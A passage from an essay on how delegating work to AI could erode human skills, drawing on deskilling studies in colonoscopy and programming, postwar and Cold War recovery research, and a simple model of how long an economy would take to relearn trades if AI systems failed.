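Argentina had no war damage to repair and could trade in the same growing world market as Europe. It had long been rich: in 1913 Buenos Aires was among the twenty cities with the most telephones per person, and in 1929 Argentina had about as many motor vehicles per person as France or Germany. After the Second World War it could afford to lend money to Finland. But it fell far behind France and West Germany after Perón's policies had cut its exports. Access to working economies abroad was of limited use to a country that could not pay for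 their goods. However, Argentina was not recovering from a collapse, so it is better evidence about long-term growth than about rebuilding.

### How close any of them came to isolation

All of these countries had some access to at least one working economy abroad. Even the Soviet Union, the most closed of them, used American trucks, German machinery and Finnish cable.

Finland came closest, in the winter of 1944-45. It lost the food it had been getting from Germany when it made peace with the Soviet Union. From October 1944 to May 1945, its imports were a quarter of their level in the same months before the war, and its exports were 4 percent of theirs. Finns roofed their buildings with wooden shingles and hammered old nails straight to reuse them.

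But the Finns had a neighbour, Sweden, whose economy was undamaged. Sweden supplied three-quarters of Finland's imports in those months, including 150,000 tons of grain, and sold Finland some of the materials for reparations on credit. Pihkala regards the Swedish government's promise of food as a precondition for the armistice. Finland's near-isolation lasted less than a year, and by 1946 its total output was above its prewar level.

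## How delegating work to AI affects the skills people keep

West Germany and Finland recovered with engineers, miners and managers who had done similar work for years. AI delegation means handing work to AI systems so fully that people stop practising it, and it is economy-wide when most sectors do this at the same time. Economy-wide delegation could leave every factory and office intact while fewer and fewer people know how to run them.

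### How much work people have handed over

No country is close to economy-wide delegation. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper from the same agency, gives a share of 18 percent around the start of 2026, with a forecast of 22 percent within six months. By August, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to Census data in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. Since most firms are small, the overall share was probably a little over a fifth.

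Firms that used AI at the start of the year employed about 32 percent of workers. Individuals report more use than firms do, perhaps because some use AI without their employer counting it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of people using generative AI for work at about 41 percent in November 2025.

All these figures count any use of AI, however slight. A shop that asks a chatbot to word an advertisement counts the same as an insurer that lets AI settle its claims. In November 2025, the Census Bureau also broadened its survey question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Comparing newer figures with older ones therefore exaggerates how fast AI has spread.

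Programmers have gone much further in using AI. About 93 percent of them use AI coding tools at least once a month, according to industry surveys collected by Dubach. Many now use coding agents, which write and edit programs on request. One agent, Claude Code, lists itself as co-author on every commit, or saved change, that it makes. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counts 7.8 million such commits by 185,517 people over 13 months on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That is only about 42 per person. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that Claude Code wrote about 4 percent of all commits on the site. Other AI tools wrote some of the rest, but people evidently still wrote or edited much of the code.

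Developers who used AI also still did much of the work that follows writing code. In a study of more than 100,000 developers, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found that AI tools, including the most autonomous agents, raised commits by 180 percent but finished releases by only 30 percent. People presumably still had to decide what to build, check the code and fit it together.

Delegation could reduce skill in three ways. Experienced people may get worse at a job when they stop practising it. Newcomers may never learn the job, because AI does the simple tasks that beginners used to train on. An organisation may lose the knowledge of how its work fits together. For example, a bank could have good programmers but none who knows why its payment system works as it does. American factories lost their wartime training method in a similar way after 1945.

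### Experienced doctors and AI in colonoscopy

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports an American survey in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses were worried about losing skills. The best-known evidence of such loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021. The date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn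 into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

It is less clear that the doctors had lost any skill. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the later period they did 734 examinations with AI, about 39 each, plus some during a settling-in phase that the study left out. They still did almost half of their examinations unaided. So little assisted work could hardly have erased decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and attentive without it. Attention could presumably return faster than a lost skill.

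The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, such software has typically raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors spent less time looking. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, but the centres had no record of why more than a third of the patients had come, or of how long the doctors spent searching.

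The five women in the group of doctors account for about two-thirds of the fall. Their detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which was also the men's rate in the later period. Unusually good results often fall back towards the average by chance, and Budzyń and colleagues say this may explain the large falls at the two centres that started with the highest rates.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Each had done about 180 examinations with AI, more than four times as many as the Polish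 doctors.

The Norwegian result is compatible with a small loss of skill. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were an estimated 7 percent lower after they stopped using AI than before they started, with a plausible range from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. The Polish estimate, 31 percent lower, lies outside that range, although it is also uncertain. The two estimates cover different kinds of growth, and the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors switched back and forth. But the Norwegian comparison was planned in advance, and the doctors had much more time with the software, so the result deserves at least as much weight. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

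Evidence on experienced programmers is less direct. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that when a group of developers suddenly lost access to ChatGPT, their code output fell by 6.4 percent. That drop measures the help they lost. Testing their skill would require comparing their unaided output with their output before they first used AI. Programmers also continue to get some practice while using AI. *Evolving with AI* (2026) examined two years of records from programmers' editing software and found that those who used AI ran debugging sessions, in which they look for faults, about as often at the end as at the start, while those who did not use AI debugged less over time.

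### Programmers learning a new library

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The quiz lasted 25 minutes, according to Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs Tamkin.

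The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 percent difference, although 4.15 is about 15 percent of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 in the other group did not.

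Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
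| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher on the quiz. But these groups were very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so curious or able programmers may have been more likely both to ask for explanations and to score well.

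A school experiment avoids this problem, because the researchers decided which kind of AI, if any, each student got. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes how Hamsa Bastani and colleagues split nearly 1,000 high-school students into three groups. One practised maths with a chatbot that could supply answers, one with an AI tutor that made them work towards the answer, and one without AI. Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the chatbot and 127 percent higher with the tutor than without AI. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the tutor group did no worse. The tool's design therefore mattered, and good practice scores were a poor guide to what students had learned.

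Losing AI may also make people less willing to try. In an experiment by Grace Liu and colleagues, reported in The Independent Singapore's *The AI shortcut*, people practised questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Once the AI was taken away, those who had practised with it answered fewer questions correctly and skipped more than people who had never had it. Their lower scores may therefore partly reflect less effort as well as less knowledge.

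### Beginners who did well with AI

Other beginners have learned as much with AI as without it, or more. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained in colonoscopy with AI later did better examinations than doctors trained in the usual way. The study used past records from only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

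The Norwegian trial followed seven inexperienced doctors. They found polyps in 31.9 percent of patients before using AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after they stopped using it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the rate after AI was about the same as the rate before it. AI helped these doctors while they used it but had no clear lasting effect in either direction, although three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

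Tsipursky also cites a field study suggesting that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with AI's help. By contrast, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites one study which found that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT.

These results are probably mixed because learners still do more of the work with some tools than with others. Colonoscopy software points to a suspicious spot, but the trainee still steers the instrument, looks at the spot and decides what to do, whereas a coding assistant can do the whole task. If so, a firm could train its beginners with AI if it made them attempt the work themselves, but it would save less time than it hoped.

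### Code its owners do not understand

Evidence that organisations forget how their work fits together is mostly indirect. It comes largely from tests of whether programmers understand code that AI wrote for them.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions from memory about their own code, such as what a particular piece was for. Finally, they had to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent.

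The students with the agent built better websites and finished sooner, but they scored much lower on the questions. They did slightly better at adding features because they had started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first websites were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at adding features.

With the agent, weaker students produced websites as accurate as stronger students' websites, although the stronger students understood their code better. A manager who judged employees by their finished work could therefore miss that some did not understand it. The students reported understanding less with the agent but still preferred it because it was quick and easy.

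*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel and Klünder, 2026) found a smaller effect among 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant did one programming task with an AI chatbot and another without. The researchers then planted faults in the code and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants were 20 percent faster and found 11 percent more of the faults in code they had written themselves than in code they had written with the chatbot. Each person worked both ways, so differences in ability between people cannot easily explain the result.

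A team can cope with one member who does not understand a piece of code if someone else does. That knowledge spreads partly through conversation, which may be getting rarer. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed developers, who said that when they programmed with AI, they talked problems through with colleagues less, read less documentation, had less control over the design and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing faults about as often as before, which fits the editing records in *Evolving with AI*.

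Developers sometimes misjudge their own work. Dubach recounts an experiment METR ran in early 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed they had been 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about surveys of this kind.

A study of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to, used records of what people did. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that after the launch of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, the projects' core contributors wrote less code relative to other contributors and reviewed more of other people's. The paper puts the fall in their commits at 42.9 percent, which it calculates as exp(0.357) − 1. That is the formula for an increase. The matching decrease is smaller:

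1 − exp(−0.357) ≈ 0.30

The core contributors also reviewed code in more projects than before. This may have given them a broader view, and reviewing can teach people how a system works. But it also meant that a few experienced people were checking more code they had not written. If they left, a project could lose much of the knowledge of how its parts fit together. In Italy, by contrast, most of the managers who had trained in America stayed with their firms and could pass on what they knew.

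### Longer periods and whole workforces

Shen and Tamkin quizzed programmers minutes after the tasks, and the Polish study ended after three months, whereas economy-wide delegation would last for decades. Each study covered only one kind of task. The programmers knew little about Trio, but more than half had at least seven years' programming experience. They and the Polish doctors worked in professions where many people had trained without AI and could correct their mistakes. If those people stopped practising too, the losses could be much larger than the studies suggest.

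Even if experienced people forgot nothing, their skills would be lost as they retired. Suppose careers last 40 years, equal numbers of people retire each year, and from now on no newcomer learns to do the job unaided. A quarter of the workforce would lack the skill after ten years, half after twenty and everyone after forty. For the first ten years a firm would hardly notice, because at least three-quarters of its staff could still do the job when the AI failed. West German workers, by comparison, had only a few years of disrupted production, which left them little time to forget their trades.

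Some skill losses may also become harder to measure as delegation spreads, because researchers need people who will work without AI. In an early trial of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 percent of the group without AI had used it anyway. In another, about a quarter did so despite a clear warning, and the researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. METR had a similar problem in 2026 when it tried to repeat its study of programmers' productivity. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that developers had come to rely on AI so much that they would not join a group working without it. METR therefore could not test whether they could still write code alone.

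## Relearning with no outside economy to learn from

Suppose most economies have delegated most of their work to AI, and then the AI systems stop working. A shared fault or an attack might disable them, or governments might switch them off because nobody trusted them anymore. The power stations, farms and hospitals would still be there, but few people would know how to run them.

Western Europe in 1947 had the opposite shortage, since its miners and engineers knew their trades but lacked food, coal and dollars. A ship could bring American wheat in a few weeks, but training an engineer takes years. The rebound Jánossy described would also do little for an economy that had lost its skills, because it depends on a workforce that has kept its training.

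Some factories might not survive the change. *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* (Hill, 1987) reviews American research on how economies might recover from disasters, including a study of factories that have to shut down in a hurry. The most vulnerable were oil refineries and petrochemical works, blast furnaces and coke ovens, aluminium smelters and explosives plants. If governments withdrew AI gradually, operators could close such plants safely, provided some of them still knew how.

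### The argument and its premises

The argument that recovery would be extremely slow, or would never happen, has three premises:

1. People can relearn a job only from others who can still do it.
2. If every sector of an economy delegates its work for long enough, nobody in that economy can still do it.
3. If every economy delegates its work in this way, nobody abroad can do it either.

If all three were true, there would be no teachers anywhere.

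Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give reasons to expect something like the second and third premises. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to competitors that hand control to AI. States would face similar pressure, since a country that relied on people for defence or economic development could fall behind its rivals. The paper also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. A trade could therefore start losing recruits before AI could do the work.

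But Kulveit and colleagues worry more about people losing influence than about them losing know-how. They fear that economies and states would stop serving people once they no longer needed people's work, and that this loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible". The AI systems in their scenario keep running. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument about relearning drops that assumption and concerns what people could do if the systems failed.

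*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more similar scenario, in which small disruptions gradually weaken a society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The failure of AI could be such an event. But the paper works out a different pathway, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive.

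The third premise depends on countries losing their skills for the same reasons. Suppose there are twenty large economies, and each has a one in ten chance of keeping some essential trade alive. If those chances are independent, the probability that the trade disappears everywhere is:

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

If all twenty economies face the same prices and buy the same AI, they may all keep the trade or all lose it, in which case the probability of losing it everywhere is 0.9. The numbers are invented to illustrate why having many countries gives little protection if they all respond to the same pressures.

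### Recovery from nuclear war

Cold War researchers faced a similar problem when they asked whether the United States could rebuild itself after a nuclear attack. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research institute RAND, directed the work for its *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958). In his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he divided the United States into two imaginary countries, one made up of the largest cities and the other of the remaining towns and countryside. He argued that the second could survive without the first and rebuild it in about ten years.

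Hill recounts a calculation by the economist Paul Clark for the 1958 study. Clark assumed that an attack completely destroyed the fifty largest metropolitan areas, which had a third of the population and more than half of the manufacturing capacity. He estimated that output would be 56 percent of its pre-attack level after one year. After ten years, it would be 89 percent if the survivors invested at a constant rate, or 128 percent if they held down consumption for the first five years and invested more.

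The surviving towns in this calculation are an outside resource for the destroyed cities. They can help only if their people have the right skills, which the researchers mostly took for granted. According to Hill, such studies typically assumed that the labour supply fell in proportion to the population. By that method, there would be no loss of labour if AI failed, because everybody would still be alive.

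A later study for the American Congress, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, paid more attention to skills. According to the study, rural people would be more likely to survive than city people, so the survivors would lack some key industrial and technical skills. One ruined city could count on help from the rest of the country, but the study raises the question "Who is able to help?" after an attack on 250 cities.

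Even then, some help could have come from abroad. Hill points out that most of this research covered only the American economy, although many other countries would probably escape direct damage. If every country had delegated its work to AI, there would be no unaffected country to help.

In April 1963 the economist Jack Hirshleifer completed a survey of major historical disasters for the US Air Force and found no support for the popular idea of a "regression to savagery", according to Essential Scholars (2023). In *Economic Recovery*, Hirshleifer (1965) expected the survivors of a nuclear war to suffer a period of privation but saw no reason in history for pessimism about their eventual recovery.

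Within a few days of the wartime raids, Hamburg had restored adequate electricity, gas and telegraph services, and its central bank reopened on the seventh day. The city regained 80 percent of its former productivity within months, according to a passage quoted by Econlib (2011). But the rest of Germany was still working, and Hamburg's surviving workers knew their jobs. In the cases Hill reviews, earthquakes and tornadoes also did little lasting economic harm to American towns, partly because money for rebuilding came from elsewhere. After the Alaskan earthquake of 1964, outside supplies kept food and housing prices from rising.

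Hirshleifer's encyclopedia article *Disaster and Recovery* quotes John Stuart Mill on how quickly countries recover from war and natural disasters. Mill attributed this largely to the skill and knowledge that survivors kept after losing their possessions. If he was right, past recoveries suggest that countries can quickly replace lost buildings and machines, but provide little evidence about how they would recover lost skills.

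Hirshleifer found that an economy could collapse with "no obvious destruction of resources" (quoted in DBx, 2021, *Quotation of the Day*). The causes he observed were threats to property and the breakdown of money. Germany had some of the same problems before its currency reform. These cases show that intact factories are not enough to keep an economy running, but the workers still had their skills and could start again once somebody restored order or issued sound money.

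### A model of relearning

A simple model can show when outside teachers matter most. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let S be the number of people who can do the work and R the number the economy needs. E is the number of outside teachers, which stays constant. Each skilled worker and each outside teacher trains k people a year, and the new workers become teachers in turn. After one year, the number of skilled workers is:

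S₁ = S + k(S + E)

Adding E to both sides gives:

S₁ + E = (1 + k)(S + E)

The total number of teachers therefore grows by a factor of 1 + k each year. The time T until the economy has all the skilled workers it needs is:

T = ln((R + E) / (S + E)) / ln(1 + k)

In the table, R is 1, so S is the share of the necessary workers who still have the skill. Every two teachers train one person a year, so k = 0.5.

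| Skilled share at the start | Years alone | Years with outside teachers (E = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 11.4 | 4.3 |
| 0.001 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| 0 | Never | 4.4 |

Outside teachers save more time when fewer skilled workers remain. If half remain, the outsiders increase the teaching staff by 40 percent and save less than five months. If only 1 percent remain, the same number of outsiders multiply the staff by 21 and save seven years. If none remain, only outsiders can begin the teaching.

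This is why evidence from postwar Europe could mislead. The excluded Italian firms managed without American instruction because they already knew their trades, as in the first row of the table. Outside help can have a modest effect in that case and still be decisive in the lower rows.

The table also weakens the argument for permanent collapse. One skilled worker in a thousand is enough for a full recovery in 17 years, because pupils become teachers. Recovery is impossible only if the number of skilled workers is exactly zero, so the second and third premises have to be almost literally true for the argument to hold.

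The results depend heavily on k. Half a pupil a year may be reasonable for simple factory work, but it is optimistic for surgery or running a nuclear reactor. With k = 0.1, an economy starting from 1 percent would need 48 years alone and 18 with outside teachers. The model also leaves out retirement, and the original teachers would have retired long before the 48 years were over.

Teaching also takes skilled workers away from jobs such as keeping a power station running. Paul Clark's two estimates describe a similar trade-off, in which Americans who consumed less for five years had much higher output after ten. But an economy with very few engineers might not be able to spare any to teach. Teachers also need willing pupils, as British industry's response to its American visits showed. People without electricity, though, would have a stronger reason to learn than firms with full order books.

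Finally, an economy might keep half its skilled workers but have nobody who can repair its transformers, and a single number for skill would not show this. Hill describes a 1965 study in which J. Wright and B. Smith assumed that an attack had destroyed part of American industry. They calculated that the economy would stop completely if every industry needed all its usual inputs, but that nearly all of the surviving capacity would remain usable if industries could do without some of them. The effect of a missing skill would likewise depend on whether people could work around it. Another study that Hill cites estimated that mismatches in the supply of labour could cut manufacturing output by about 20 percent.

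### The race against dwindling stocks

Even a recovery that is certain to succeed may take too long. Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, asked what resources the survivors of an attack would need to support themselves permanently. He called an economy viable if it could feed its workers, replace its worn-out equipment and meet fixed commitments such as defence, all without outside aid. In the version of his model that Hill gives, the least capital that will do this satisfies:

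L · f(K/L) = cL + dK + F

L is the number of workers and K the amount of capital. The left side is their output. On the right, cL is what the workers need to live on, dK replaces worn-out capital, and F (Hill's R) covers the fixed commitments. An economy with more capital than this can grow, but one with less can recover only if it has stored food to live on while it rebuilds. Winter therefore saw recovery as a race between rebuilding productive capacity and running out of stocks.

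After a failure of AI, the economy would have the capital but lack the skilled workers. It would have to train them before its stocks ran out, much as an economy short of capital would have to rebuild in time. To extend the illustration, suppose an economy can support its population once it has half the skilled workers it needs. Starting from 1 percent, it would reach that point in 9.6 years alone or 3 years with outside teachers. Its stocks would have to cover a shrinking shortfall throughout, and countries usually store only enough food for months.

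In one respect this race would be harder after a failure of AI than after a nuclear war, because the whole population would still need to eat. The study for Congress expected few essential goods apart from medicines to be desperately short at first after a nuclear war, because so many potential users would be dead.

A country that lost the race would have to cut its consumption to whatever it could produce. According to Atomic Archive, this would probably reduce production further and start a downward spiral that could, at worst, end in the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages. According to the same study, a few million people could sustain a fairly modern economy in favourable circumstances. The outcome depends mostly on how well they organise themselves, which is hard to predict.

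An intact economy abroad could send teachers to speed up relearning. It could also send goods to keep people alive in the meantime, as Sweden did when it fed Finland in the winter of 1944-45. If every country had delegated its work to AI, each would have to relearn it without teachers or goods from abroad.

### Written and recorded knowledge

People often learn a job from manuals, textbooks and recordings without meeting anyone who does it, so the first premise is wrong about many kinds of work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, for example, most of the programmers without AI managed to use a code library that was new to them.

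Those programmers already knew how to program, however, and the new library was a small addition. The American Factory Performance Reports of the 1950s were likewise for people who already ran a plant. A retired chemist might learn to run a fertiliser plant from its manuals, but someone with no scientific training would probably need years of preparation first. Records therefore become less useful as people lose the skills needed to use them.

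Video is better than print at recording tacit knowledge. A film can show how hard a welder presses and how quickly she moves. A pupil can watch it a hundred times, but he can't find out from it what he is doing wrong. Many jobs also depend on senses that film doesn't record, since an operator may notice a fault by its smell or by a vibration in the floor.

People can also learn from the machines themselves. European firms could learn from American products by taking them apart, and people in this scenario would have whole factories to study. But AI would have run those factories, and perhaps redesigned them to suit itself. If only AI had used the manuals, they might contain errors that no one had noticed. Oertel and Klünder's participants had trouble finding faults even in code they had helped to write, and here people would be trying to understand systems they had played no part in.

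Storing the records is a simpler problem. They would be of little use if people needed the failed AI to find or open them, so someone would have to keep copies on paper or on ordinary computers.

### Retired workers and deliberate practice

Retired people could extend the period in which recovery is fairly easy. If careers last 40 years and most people can still teach for 15 years after they retire, teachers would remain available for 55 years after the last newcomer learned the job. They would not have to work full shifts, and even in the last few years a handful of them could make a slow recovery possible where there would otherwise be none.

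How much they would remember is uncertain. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear loss of skill among experienced doctors, but those doctors had used AI for much less time than a retirement lasts.

Their knowledge might also be out of date. American industry had a small version of this problem when it replaced pneumatic controls, which work by air pressure, with electronic ones. Hill cites a 1975 study that identified this change as a risk because electronic controls were much more vulnerable to nuclear attack and most of their parts came from a few places. An engineer who had spent his career on pneumatic controls would have understood what the plant was supposed to do, but would have needed new training to repair the electronic ones. Someone who retired before AI redesigned a plant would have the same problem to a greater degree.

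An economy could instead keep some people practising every essential trade. In the model, keeping 1 percent of the skilled workers is enough for the economy to recover in 11.4 years rather than never. Keeping 10 percent would cost ten times as much and shorten the recovery to 5.7 years. If the model is right, the first 1 percent is therefore worth far more than the next 9 percent.

Cold War researchers favoured preparations of this kind. Hill reports that the 1958 study recommended stockpiling construction materials and sheltering complete plants for making durable goods such as metals and machinery. Winter also tentatively judged how large an attack would make viability unlikely without preparation.

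The main obstacle to deliberate practice is the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A firm that kept a human crew would be paying for a safeguard that mostly benefited everyone else, so its competitors could undercut it. Firms would be unlikely to keep crews for long on their own, so governments would have to require or fund them. Governments might also lose interest after decades without a failure.

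The practice would also have to cover faults and emergencies. A crew that watches an AI run a refinery and takes over for one afternoon a year would learn to handle a normal afternoon, but might never see a fire or a blocked pipe. Unless the crew regularly trained newcomers, the skill would disappear when its members retired.

### Late adopters

Some countries and trades would probably delegate to AI later than others. American programmers, for example, already use AI far more than American firms in general do. If the systems failed while these differences were still large, early adopters could relearn skills from late adopters, including those in other sectors of their own economy.

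The pressure to delegate is also uneven. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist delegating to be displaced eventually. This is plausible for exporters and armies because they have direct competitors, but less convincing for a farmer who grows food mainly for her own family, or for a low-wage country where AI and robots would save little money. Some religious communities might refuse on principle. The third premise is therefore unlikely to be completely true if it means every economy and every trade.

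Even a small late adopter could help the delegated economies recover. Suppose nobody in those economies can do a certain job, and the late adopters can supply only one teacher for every thousand workers needed. In the model, E is then 0.001 and recovery takes 17 years. With two hundred times as many teachers, it would take 4.4 years.

They might not know the right trades, though. A country of small farms could show others how to grow food with simple tools, but not how to operate a semiconductor plant. Food is more urgent, so that country's help could decide whether a larger economy became viable at all. People could also aim for older technology at first. The outdated European factories that American surveyors criticised after the war had still supported some of the richest societies in the world.

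The late adopters would have losses of their own, because they would probably have been buying fuel, medicines and machine parts from the economies that failed. They might need their teachers at home before sending any abroad. The United States could be generous in 1948 partly because its own economy was working fully.

### Other AI systems

The scenario makes the strong assumption that every useful AI system fails or has to be withdrawn. If a fault affected only one company's systems, the others could continue. Engineers might also repair the failed systems quickly. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years of training and cannot be copied, whereas AI can be copied for the cost of computing power. A society might therefore restore its AI much sooner than it could retrain its people.

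In that case people would need supplies for a few weeks or months and might not have to relearn much. But the repairs would require engineers who understood the systems, and if AI had also taken over AI development, their skills could have disappeared along with others.

An older or independent system could also teach. Copies could teach millions of people at once. This would remove the shortage of teachers in the model, although pupils would still need time to practise. The AI tutor in the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues did not set students back, which is mildly encouraging. But it only helped with practice, so the experiment does not show that AI could teach a trade to people who have nobody else to ask.

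Whether older AI systems could help people relearn would depend largely on why the main systems had failed. If chips or data centres had stopped working, older systems might not run either, except for small ones on ordinary computers. If people had withdrawn AI because they no longer trusted it, they would have to decide whether older versions shared the fault. Beginners would struggle to check what these systems taught them. They could test advice about starting an engine by trying it, but wrong advice about a chemical plant could kill them before they discovered the error.

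A system that knows enough to teach every trade could presumably also do much of the work, and people short of food and electricity would be tempted to let it. They would recover their output sooner but learn little.

### Rediscovery

People worked out every existing trade at some point without a teacher who already knew it, so the model is wrong to say that an economy with no skilled workers can never recover. One can correct it by adding a small number of people, a, who work out the job for themselves each year:

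S₁ = S + kS + a

This has the same effect as having a/k outside teachers. If one person for every thousand the economy needs succeeds each year, then a = 0.001, and with k = 0.5 this is equivalent to E = 0.002. An economy that starts with no experts would recover in about 15 years. With a tenth as many discoverers, it would still recover in 21 years, because discovery only has to produce the first few experts, who can then teach the others.

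People in this position would also have large advantages over the original inventors. They would know the job was possible, and they would have working examples and any surviving records to study. Experience would then improve their methods, as it did in American aircraft factories during the war.

The correction probably still understates how hard rediscovery would be, because it treats each trade separately. To restart a steelworks, people need electricity and spare parts, and the makers of those parts need steel. A country would have to recover many trades in roughly the right order while keeping its people fed. Finland built up its metal industry within eight years, but it had engineers, working factories and foreign suppliers throughout.

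The surviving plant would also decay while people were learning to use it. If it lost 5 percent of its capacity each year for lack of maintenance, less than half would remain after 15 years. By then people might know how to run a power station, but they would also have to learn how to build one.
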